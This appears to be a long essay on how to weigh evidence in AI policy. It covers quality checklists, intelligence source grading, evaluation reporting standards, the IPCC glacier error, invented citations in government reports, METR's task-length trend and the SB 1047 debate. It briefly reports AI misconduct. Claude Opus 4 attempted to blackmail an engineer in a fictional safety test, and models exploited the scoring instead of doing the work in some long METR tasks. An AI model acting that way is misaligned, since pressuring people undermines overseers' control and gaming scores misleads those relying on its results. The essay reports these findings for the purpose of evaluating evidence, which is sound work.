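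More seriously, a high score on one question can make up for a zero on another. A white paper earns 11 points if it is by a well-known expert at a reputable organisation, has a clear aim, question, population and date, says something new and takes a side in a current debate. It passes even if it has no stated method or references, is one-sided, serves its author's interests and draws conclusions that its data don't support.

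Analysts can prevent this by making some questions compulsory. Whether the data support the conclusion is an obvious candidate.

Later reviews have shortened the checklist and chosen their own thresholds. *Generative AI for Software Architecture. Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions* (2025) rejected grey sources that averaged below 0.5 out of 1. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) used five criteria and also set its threshold at the midpoint. *From 6G Capabilities to Software-Business Value* (2026) required 60% on 13 questions, while *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) required 10 points out of 15, or 67%. Judged by their original scores, all five sources would meet the first three thresholds, though the thesis would score exactly the 60% required by the third. The thesis and the blog post would not meet the fourth.

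Quality scores may also have little effect on which sources are admitted. The software architecture review's search found 433 grey sources, and the quality check removed only two. Most of the selection happens earlier, when analysts search and then discard off-topic sources. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) discloses that a verification challenge blocked most of its Google searches, so only ten of 34 returned anything, and quality scoring could not recover any sources the blocked searches missed.

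### Scoring a system card and a preprint

Applying the checklist to two sources of AI safety evidence makes it easier to judge. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) describes Anthropic's safety tests of the two models. The preprint by Hong and colleagues examines whether chatbots help novices with laboratory work. The example scores below are ones that a lenient scorer and a strict scorer could each defend, with 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no.

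| Criterion and maximum | System card, lenient | System card, strict | Preprint, lenient | Preprint, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer (4) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Method (6) | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 |
| Objectivity (4) | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Date (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links to other sources (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Impact (1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Outlet (1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
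| Total (20) | 18 | 12.5 | 19.5 | 16 |

Both scorers give the system card no points for freedom from vested interests, since Anthropic sells the models. They differ on balance, where the lenient scorer gives full credit because the card includes embarrassing results, such as the model's attempts to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario. They also differ on method. The card covers many tests in varying detail, so the strict scorer gives it half a point each for its methods and limits and none for "a specific question".

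The strict scorer takes half a point off the preprint because the claim in its abstract is stronger than the confidence interval supports. The scorer also treats the researchers' reliance on AI companies to switch off the safety classifiers as a minor tie to industry.

The checklist does not mention preprints or system cards, so neither document fits its outlet tiers. A scorer could treat both like white papers or like blog posts, and that choice alone changes the score by a full point.

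Both sources pass Garousi's threshold whether the strict or the lenient scorer rates them. If the threshold were two-thirds of the points, the strict scorer would exclude the system card. If the lenient scorer rated the card and the strict one rated the preprint, their order would reverse, with the card scoring 18 and the preprint 16. The same people should therefore score every source, or at least a shared sample.

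The table also shows how small the penalty for a conflict of interest is. Anthropic loses one point out of 20 for its direct stake in the results, though the reviews of passive smoking suggest that a stake can matter more than everything else on the list. Readers can apply a heavier penalty only if the analyst publishes the separate scores. *Vibe Coding in Practice* does this and gives a reason for each score, and *From 6G Capabilities to Software-Business Value* publishes scores for each study.

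Even when the scoring is sound, a total can hide important differences between papers. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) used five criteria of its own to score papers that propose research agendas. Three papers scored 0.7. One of these failed completely on explaining its methods and lost half a point on another criterion, while another met every criterion at least partly. An analyst who cared mostly about methods would not rate these two equally.

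### Grading the source and the claim separately

A checklist produces one score for a whole document, but a system card may contain a hundred claims of varying quality. Intelligence services deal with this by giving every report two grades, one for the source and one for the information. People often call this system the Admiralty code because British naval intelligence developed it around the Second World War. NATO countries still use versions of it.

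| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

To grade a claim, the analyst first picks a letter based on the source's record, competence and access. The analyst then sets the source aside and picks a number based on whether the claim is plausible, fits what else is known and has independent confirmation. An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a judgment, not that the source or claim has received the lowest grade.

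The anonymous blogger's report that a chatbot gets a question wrong would be rated F1 once other people had tried the question and got the same result. OpenAI might be rated B as a source on its own models. Its reported score of 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 would then be B1, because ARC Prize ran the test. Its claim that Astra never went beyond its authorised target would be B6, or perhaps B3, until someone else repeated the test. A checklist would give all of OpenAI's claims in the launch post the same score.

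American intelligence analysts also have to explain their sources in words. Intelligence Community Directive 206 (ICD 206), which the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, sets the rules for sourcing in finished reports. An analyst who follows it works in three steps:

1. Cite the source of each significant piece of reporting, so that a reader can find it.
2. Add a source descriptor, a short note on whatever affects the quality of the source. This can include its access to the facts, expertise, motives and possible bias, the age of the information, and the chance that somebody is trying to deceive.
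3. Where possible, write a source summary statement on the evidence as a whole. It explains how strong the evidence is, which sources matter most to the main judgements, and where sources support or contradict each other.

A regulator would learn more about Astra's 99.9% from a two-sentence descriptor than from "B1". The descriptor could read, "ARC Prize, which created the test, obtained this score using memory features designed by OpenAI. With its standard software, the best score was 62.7%."

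Descriptions take longer to write than grades, and an analyst can't rank 400 of them the way they could rank grades. It makes sense to screen sources with a checklist and write descriptions for the few on which the conclusion depends.

### What a report has to disclose first

A scorer can't assess a method that the developer hasn't described. If a system card gives only a test's name and a percentage, any score for the method is a guess, so an honest scorer would write "cannot be judged".

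Several governments have tried to agree on what testers should disclose. Nine countries and the European Union belong to what used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which met in San Diego in 2025. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises what the members agree on. Testers should decide what an evaluation is for before designing it. They should report each evaluation separately, with estimates of uncertainty and enough detail about their methods and choices for others to repeat it. They should state whether they tried to get the best performance out of the model or to reproduce ordinary use. They should also check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts.

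These are general principles with no pass mark. The members did not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be, or on how much testers should publish when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, is more specific. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It groups its requirements under six headings. Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 62% of the questions in a virology test correctly. Under STREAM, the report should explain the following:

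- Threat relevance: which dangerous ability the test measures, and what score would raise or remove concern.
- Test construction and grading: how many questions there were, who wrote them, and who or what marked the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model took the test, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to get good answers.
- Model performance: how much the score varied between runs.
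- Baseline: how people did on the same test, and who they were.
- Interpretation: what the developer concluded, and what result would have changed its mind.

Readers need several of these details together. If experts score 55%, for example, a score of 62% on 500 questions shows that the model beats them, but the same score on 50 questions doesn't.

A developer can meet every STREAM requirement and still have run a bad test. The standard shows whether readers have enough detail to judge the test, but someone still has to judge it. It also can't reveal tests that a company ran and left out of its report. It does give scorers a fair way to treat missing details, because a developer that has seen the template and leaves out the number of questions in its test has chosen to do so.

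### Scorers disagree

The most common objection to this view is that scores look objective but depend on who gives them. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* acknowledges that judging grey sources remains somewhat subjective even with explicit criteria and a checklist.

In *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems*, two reviewers independently scored 28 papers on five criteria each and gave the same answer on 97 of 140 items, or 69.3%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would have happened by chance, by measuring the improvement on chance as a share of the largest improvement possible. The reported kappa was 0.47, a little under half, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of items. The reviewers settled the other 43 items by discussion, and no paper was excluded because of its score.

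Scorers sometimes agree more closely. *Architectural Degradation* (2025), which used an extended version of Garousi's criteria and a third author to settle disputes, reports "good to excellent agreement". How well people agree probably depends on how factual the questions are. Two scorers will often differ on whether a document is balanced, but rarely on whether it has a date.

Averaging several people's ratings also makes them more reliable. Marcoci and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, had 15 people rate 64 practice intelligence reports against the US standards for analysis, which include describing sources properly. Individual ratings were unreliable despite training, but the reliability of group averages was good to excellent. They recommended using at least three raters. By a standard formula, if one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability kr/(1 + (k −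 1)r), so averaging three raters raises reliability from 0.4 to 0.67. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all three admire the same laboratory, their average will be consistent but biased in its favor.

Disagreement between scorers is also less damaging here than in peer review, as long as the analyst publishes both sets of scores so that readers can see which judgements are open to dispute. When NeurIPS committees disagree, authors and readers usually see only one decision.

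### Two scales that become one

The intelligence system has its own problem, which appears in the grades from US Army field exercises examined in *Certitude Judgments in an Operational Environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968). The great majority of those grades paired A with 1, B with 2 and so on, so the graders seem to have made a single judgement and recorded it on both scales.

Some connection between the grades is expected, because reliable sources make more true claims. The harm comes when a grader works out the number from the letter. Suppose a source is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a grader adds a 2 for that reason alone. A reader who starts with even odds and takes the 2 as separate evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, when the evidence supports only 80%. Combinations such as F1 and B5, where the second scale is most useful,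 also disappear.

More recent experiments suggest that people find these mixed grades hard to use. In *Meta-informational Cue Inconsistency and Judgment of Information Accuracy*, Mandel and colleagues asked professional intelligence analysts, 25 in one experiment and 27 in the other, to use the grades to estimate the probability that information was accurate. The further apart the letter and number were, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent each analyst was when the same combination came up again.

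AI policy analysts could reduce the problem by having one person grade the source and another grade the claim without knowing who made it. Adding a sentence of explanation also helps, because a grade such as "B5: usually careful laboratory, but four other teams got the opposite result" is hard to misread.

### The Himalayan glaciers

Rules about sources also fail when nobody enforces them. The best-known case is the IPCC's 2007 report, whose chapter on Asia stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the current rate. The chapter cited a 2005 report by WWF, the conservation charity, for this claim.

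WWF had taken the date from a 1999 *New Scientist* article, which was based on comments by an Indian glaciologist and not on a published study. Cogley, Kargel and colleagues traced the error in a letter to *Science*, *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010). They also found a 1996 report by a Russian scientist who expected the world's glaciers outside the polar regions to shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2350. The IPCC chapter gave the same two areas for the Himalayas alone and gave the year as 2035, apparently because somebody had swapped the digits.

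The claim was physically implausible. Cogley and colleagues calculated that the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast after 1999 as over the previous four decades. The same part of the chapter had an arithmetic error that anyone could have caught. It said one glacier had retreated 2,840 metres between 1845 and 1966, or 135.2 metres a year. The correct rate is 23.5 metres a year, because the distance was divided by 21 years instead of 121.

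The IPCC already had a rule for unreviewed sources. Authors had to assess their quality and validity critically, and the sources had to be marked as unreviewed in the reference list. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, questioned the passage on the glaciers before publication, but the authors left the date in the report, though it did not appear in the summary for policymakers. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that it had not applied its standards of evidence properly.

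Banning grey literature would have excluded much of what is known about energy costs or local damage, which comes from governments, companies and charities. By one count, 84% of the references in the IPCC's 2001 volume on physical science were peer-reviewed, compared with 59% in the volume on impacts and only 36% in the volume on reducing emissions. Pouget and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe the IPCC's scientists as relying on peer-reviewed literature.

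The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures later in 2010. It found that few of the report's many unreviewed sources were marked as such. It recommended that the IPCC enforce its rule, tell authors more precisely how to assess unreviewed work, list the types of source they may not use, and mark the rest clearly. It also wanted the editors who oversee each chapter to make sure that authors dealt with reviewers' comments.

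The IPCC adopted most of this. Its revised procedures rule out blogs and social media and advise authors that newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information. They drop the requirement to mark unreviewed sources in the reference list, so readers have to identify those sources themselves.

The ban on magazines would not have prevented the error, because the chapter cited WWF and not *New Scientist*. Garousi's checklist might not have prevented it either. The WWF report came from a well-known organisation and had a date, a clear subject and references, so it could easily have scored more than 10. An author had to look up WWF's reference for 2035 to find that it was not based on a study.

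## Tracing a claim back to its data

As with the glacier date, grading a source is no substitute for following its references. An invented article in a real journal looks peer-reviewed, seems to have academic authors with nothing to sell, and could score well on a checklist. Before grading a source, an analyst therefore has to trace the claim, which means answering five questions:

1. Does the source exist?
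2. Does it contain the claim that the citation attributes to it?
3. Did the claim start there, or does the source repeat it from somewhere else?
4. Did the test or survey behind the claim measure what the claim is about?
5. Has anyone corrected the result, or has newer evidence overtaken it?

The questions go roughly from the quickest to answer to the slowest. Looking up a reference usually takes a few minutes, and if the source doesn't exist, there is no need to ask the other questions. Finding out what a test measured can take days and require some statistics.

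### Invented references in official reports

In April 2026 South Africa's communications department released a draft national AI policy for public comment. It proposed an insurance fund for people harmed by AI and several new watchdogs, including an AI commission. According to the news site iAfrica, at least six of the 67 sources in the draft's bibliography did not exist.

In *AI Policy Debacle Shows Dangers of Technology Used Without Public Oversight*, McCrindle describes how he found six sources that seemed to be invented. He runs Article One, a civil society group, and had asked the minister for more time to comment. Days later he learned that the reference list included a fictitious journal. He looked more closely, identified the six sources, and wrote to the minister again.

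The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most plausible explanation for the false references was that it included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) adds that he admitted his department had missed them and called this "a major embarrassment". The false references don't show that an AI commission is a bad idea, but they ended the government's consultation on one.

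Consultancies have made the same mistake in work for governments. Academics alleged in 2025 that a Deloitte report for Australia's employment department contained invented references and quotations. Deloitte confirmed that generative AI tools had introduced errors into the footnotes and reference list, published a corrected version and refunded part of its fee. The Independent then reported invented citations in a 526-page Deloitte report on healthcare, which had cost the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador $1.2 million. Deloitte corrected that report too. iAfrica reports that the Canadian government now requires bidders to disclose how they intend to use AI.

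ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, admitted that two of its 2025 threat reports contained sources that AI had made up. Researchers at a German university, the Westfälische Hochschule, found that 26 of the 492 footnotes in one of the reports were incorrect.

KPMG's errors were far more extensive. In October 2025 it published a report on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It withdrew the report in June 2026, after GPTZero, the detection company that also found invented references in conference papers, had checked its 45 citations. Five were accurate, 28 had altered details and 12 were too vague to check, according to Moon (2026) in *A report on the benefits of AI*. The Indian Express' *KPMG retracts agentic AI study after researchers flag hallucinations, fake citations* reports that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal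 Railways and Transport for London said KPMG's claims about their use of AI were untrue or misleading.

Outsiders exposed the errors in all these cases, and a modest spot check would probably have found them before publication. Someone who looked up ten of South Africa's 67 references at random would have had a 64% chance of finding at least one of the six invented ones. With 20 references, the chance rises to 89%. In the ENISA report, 20 random checks would have had about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one of the 26 faulty footnotes. Spot checks suit a reader deciding whether to trust a document, but anyone about to publish one should look up every reference.

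The author, journal and title in a citation all have to lead to the same document. Language models often combine a real author and a real journal with a plausible title, so confirming that the journal exists is not enough.

### From a real source to the origin of the claim

A reference can be real and still not support the sentence it follows. KPMG's report described a chatbot called Sara that let Emirates passengers change their flights. Emirates has a Sara, but GPTZero's researchers said it was a robot assistant that couldn't change bookings. The report also said that just over 55% of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, while KPMG's own survey of chief executives, published the same month, put the figure at 71%.

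Smaller changes are easier to miss. In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with AI use accounting for about 80% of the acceleration. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the same study claimed that AI might be speeding up progress by a factor of two, which attributes the whole acceleration to AI. If AI supplied 80% of the extra 0.9, its factor would be about 1.7. METR thought the overall speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, so the difference is well within its uncertainty, but an analyst should still quote the study correctly.

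Once the wording matches, the analyst has to keep following references until one leads to a description of how the data were collected. *METR Time Horizons*, a page of figures on AI progress from the research group Epoch AI, states that its numbers come directly from METR's own analysis, so readers can tell that Epoch AI and METR are not two separate measurements. If a publisher gives no origin for its numbers, a match with another publisher's numbers in the same unusual unit is a good reason to suspect a shared source.

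### Whether the test matches the claim

After finding the data, an analyst still has to check whether they support the claim. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), breaks this into three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

The guide distinguishes between a criterion, which people can measure directly, and a construct, which they can't. Accuracy in arithmetic is a criterion and intelligence is a construct. High marks in a standard mathematics test are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but weak evidence that it is intelligent. To judge the match, Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity:

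- Content validity: the test covers all the relevant cases.
- Criterion validity: its results agree with an established standard.
- Construct validity: it measures the intended ability and not something else, such as skill at taking tests.
- External validity: the results hold in other settings.
- Consequential validity: the test takes account of what happens when people interpret and use the results.

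The guide's main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Experts with doctorates answer only 65% of them correctly, so a high score is impressive. Some developers have presented one as proof of graduate-level reasoning. The guide considers three claims that someone might base on a high score.

| Claim about the model | Does GPQA support it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
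| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | Mostly | Clear guidance on how to interpret the scores |
| It can answer graduate-level questions across specialised sciences | Only in part | Other fields, such as medicine and engineering, and open-ended questions |
| It can reason in general | Largely not | Varied kinds of reasoning, comparison with other reasoning tests, and tasks outside science |

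All three claims rest on the same score, so checking the number would not reveal the problem. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings subjective, and two careful readers could well disagree about the middle row, but they would at least be disagreeing about a specific gap in the evidence. The match between claim and evidence also has legal consequences, because the EU AI Act uses benchmark results to help classify models by risk.

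### Three publications and one dataset

The claim that the length of task AI can do doubles about every four months has become common in AI policy, and it shows how the later questions work in practice. Three organisations published versions of it in 2026. AI Futures, the group behind *AI 2027*, gave 4 to 4.5 months in April, the British government's AISI gave 4.2 months in May, and Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in June. A policy paper that cited all three would seem to have support from a forecasting group, a public body and a developer.

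AISI's 4.2-month doubling time is for METR's time horizon, so it comes from METR's measurements. AISI also runs its own cybersecurity tests, and a doubling time from those would count as separate evidence.

AI Futures relies heavily on the same data. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group as calling METR's benchmark the best one available "for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* observes that well-known charts predicting a rapid take-off often use METR's concept and dataset. AI Futures adds its own judgement when it makes forecasts, but that doesn't give it a second set of measurements. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), a METR researcher has also published a simplified version of AI Futures' forecasting model, so a forecast from METR may not be an independent check on one from AI Futures.

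Anthropic's figure has the same unit and size as the other two. Anthropic could have calculated it from private tests, so the link to METR is only probable. But unless Anthropic points to separate data, an analyst should treat the three figures as coming from one dataset.

### How METR gets a doubling time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which a model should succeed with a given probability. A 50% horizon of two hours means the model should complete half of the tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model may need only a few minutes.

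The calculation has four steps:

1. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, or estimates how long they would take.
2. It runs each model several times on every task.
3. It fits a curve for each model that relates success to task length. The curve has the form P = 1/(1 + (t/H)^b), where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
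4. It plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

METR first published the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2025. In that paper, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and said the trend might have sped up since 2024. An analyst limited to peer-reviewed sources would cite the seven-month figure and miss the later data.

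### The start date

In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, from a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on the year the trend line starts.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | New figure in months | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 6.5 | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 4.3 | 6.9 times |
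| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.9 | 17 times |

(The new figure for 2019 uses old estimates for the earliest models, which METR did not retest.)

The choice of trend greatly affects a forecast. If a model has a 12-hour horizon, its successor a year later would have a horizon of about 43 hours on the trend since 2019, 83 hours on the trend since 2023, or 209 hours on the trend since 2024. These are roughly one, two and five 40-hour weeks of human work.

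"Four months" matches the trend since 2023, but it was first used for a possible speed-up in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave the doubling time as seven months, "possibly accelerating to every 4 months in 2024". According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, that early suggestion of faster growth rested on only six data points. The figure for 2024 onwards has since fallen to about three months, while the better-supported figure for the trend since 2023 is about four. A reader who saw "four months" in both a 2025 article and a 2026 one could easily conclude that nothing had changed.

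The estimates also depend on the set of tasks. When METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. The lower estimates for the older models and the higher one for a newer model made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different quantity.

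Doubling the time horizon also doesn't represent the same amount of progress at every length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with a method that lets difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes humans. It found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o, from 2024, about 5 minutes. Trend lines that begin in 2023 or 2024 thus include this easier range, which may make progress look faster than it would on longer tasks alone.

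Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) wrongly reports that, according to METR, AI is "getting twice as good" about every seven months. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, and a model that can handle tasks twice as long may be only slightly better.

### Success rates and the March correction

A model that fails half the time is of little use for many jobs, so METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the formula above, the 80% horizon is H divided by 4^(1/b). METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. A manager who relied on the 14.5-hour figure and gave the model a day's work without checking the results would often end up with failed work.

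The doubling time is less sensitive to the choice between 50% and 80% horizons. If b is about the same for every model, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and the two grow at the same rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR finds very similar trends for both, which explains how AISI could use 80% horizons and still get a doubling time of about four months.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that involved regularisation, a statistical technique that stops a curve from following the data too closely. According to Metavert, METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is now about 12 hours, and the doubling time since 2023 is about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. The earlier figure of 14.5 hours is out of date, but the correction hardly affects the claim that the doubling time is four months.

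### How few long tasks there are

The January set has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the other 26. Its previous set had 14 long tasks, and METR had measured times for six of them, so the number of long tasks more than doubled while the number with measured times fell by one.

This leaves a lot of uncertainty about the best models. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. Metavert also cites a METR finding that, in at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours, the model had exploited the scoring instead of doing the work.

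METR published three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not regard them as robust. The highest is at least about 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. A writer could choose whichever estimate suited their argument and still cite METR truthfully.

Such errors affect the trend less than the individual horizons, because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by recalculating the results with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling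 time changed by less than 10% in every version. The post is pseudonymous and AI wrote nearly all of its code, so it would score poorly on any scale that rates sources by who produced them, but the code is public and other people can run it.

Errors in the human times that affect only long tasks would change the slope. METR's horizon estimate rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 nine months later, doubling every 3.7 months. If such errors had made the second figure 50% too high, the doubling time would be 4.9 months. ErnestScribbler suggests that there could also be a bias in the opposite direction. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, their times would be shorter than a typical expert's, and recent horizon estimates would be too low. METR's public data aren't enough to tell whether it did.

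### Software tests and ordinary work

The Stanford framework distinguishes the claim that AI can do longer tasks in METR's set from the claim that it can do longer tasks in general. METR's tasks are mostly software problems whose results a program can check, but people's jobs include a lot of other kinds of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the share of real research tasks that agents completed on their own. From March to October 2026, the estimate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight. In its January table, METR had put GPT-5's 50% horizon at more than three and a half hours. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents were still below that on the company's own research.

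OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of growth that doesn't depend on METR's tasks. If we take 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical task lengths for the two groups and fit METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, close to the popular claim, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes. The calculation draws each curve through two points and extends it well below two hours, so the 80% result is fragile. The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October, and OpenAI estimated the success rates itself.

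Naam reaches a similar conclusion about reliable performance. He calculates that, at 80% success, horizons projected from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI reports for its real work, and 41 times as long as Google's. These multiples are approximate because he is comparing a projection with companies' internal estimates. The OpenAI data still give good reason to doubt that the 50% and 80% horizons grow together outside METR's tests.

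### METR's updates in November 2026

METR's study of Anthropic, released on 5 November, found progress almost twice as fast as before. It used an index of benchmark scores rather than time horizons, so an analyst can't halve the four-month figure to get two months. Infobae reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

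On 20 November METR published new tests of public models. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the new tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some abilities was still exponential, but the models did worse where the work needed judgement. For example, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

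The same summary says that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months, but METR's paper gave seven months. Either the summary or the article behind it seems to have attributed the newer figure to the older chart, and anyone who cites the summary for that figure will repeat the mistake.

Because METR has changed its tasks again, doubling times from the new set will not be directly comparable with the January figures. A careful version of the claim therefore has to name the data it uses:

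METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. On its Time Horizon 1.1 tasks, which are mostly software problems, the length of task that leading AI models complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every four months since 2023 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 5.2 months). The doubling time is about six and a half months for models since 2019 and three months for models since 2024. METR estimated the human times for most of its longest tasks. The trend may not apply to work that is hard to grade or that needs a high success rate.

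In a one-sentence summary, an analyst could write that task length "on METR's software tests, at 50% success" has doubled about every four months since 2023. The analyst should cite METR and give the date of the data. Also citing Anthropic, AISI and AI Futures would lengthen the footnote without adding support for the claim.

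## How much evidence a decision needs

Suppose two officials accept the careful version of METR's claim and agree on everything else they have read. Both put the chance of a serious AI accident in the next ten years at 20%, but one wants a new law and the other wants to wait. They have different evidence thresholds, meaning they disagree about how probable the accident must be to justify the law.

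People seldom say publicly how much evidence a decision needs. In AI policy, they are more likely to call a proposal "evidence-based" or complain that it isn't.

### "Evidence-based" in the fight over SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill aimed mainly at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them.

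Much of the opposition to SB 1047 concerned evidence. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, on 7 August that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, and its allies called the harms "entirely theoretical" in their *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024). On 24 September, 17 researchers published a statement on the wider debate, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence of risk that meets "a high evidentiary standard".

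Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill five days later. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science" and that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". Both statements can be true only if something short of a catastrophe counts as evidence, and he did not specify what that evidence would be.

He objected mainly to the bill's design. It covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and it ignored whether a system would be used in a high-risk setting. Better evidence of catastrophic risk would not have answered that objection. Lofgren had also argued that developers would stop releasing open-source models if the law made them liable for what other people did with them. The phrase "not evidence-based" therefore covered doubts about the danger, the bill's design and its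 side effects.

Wiener rejected the charge, saying in a statement from the California State Senate that the companies themselves acknowledged that the risks were "real and rapidly increasing". Lofgren welcomed the veto and said in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that any risk framework should rest on "empirical data".

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Newsom turned to the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and others for a scientific analysis of where the technology was heading. Li, who had signed the September statement, then co-led the group behind the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025). The report took a broad view of evidence, including historical comparisons, simulations and attempts to make models misbehave.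 It pointed out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

They also listed what had changed since the veto. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. These are developer reports, and a laboratory trial that began in June found no clear effect on novices' success. But the reports gave anyone who had dismissed the risk in September 2024 a reason to reconsider.

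California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. New York followed with its RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three as sharing a core template centred on transparency and safety.

### What each side wants

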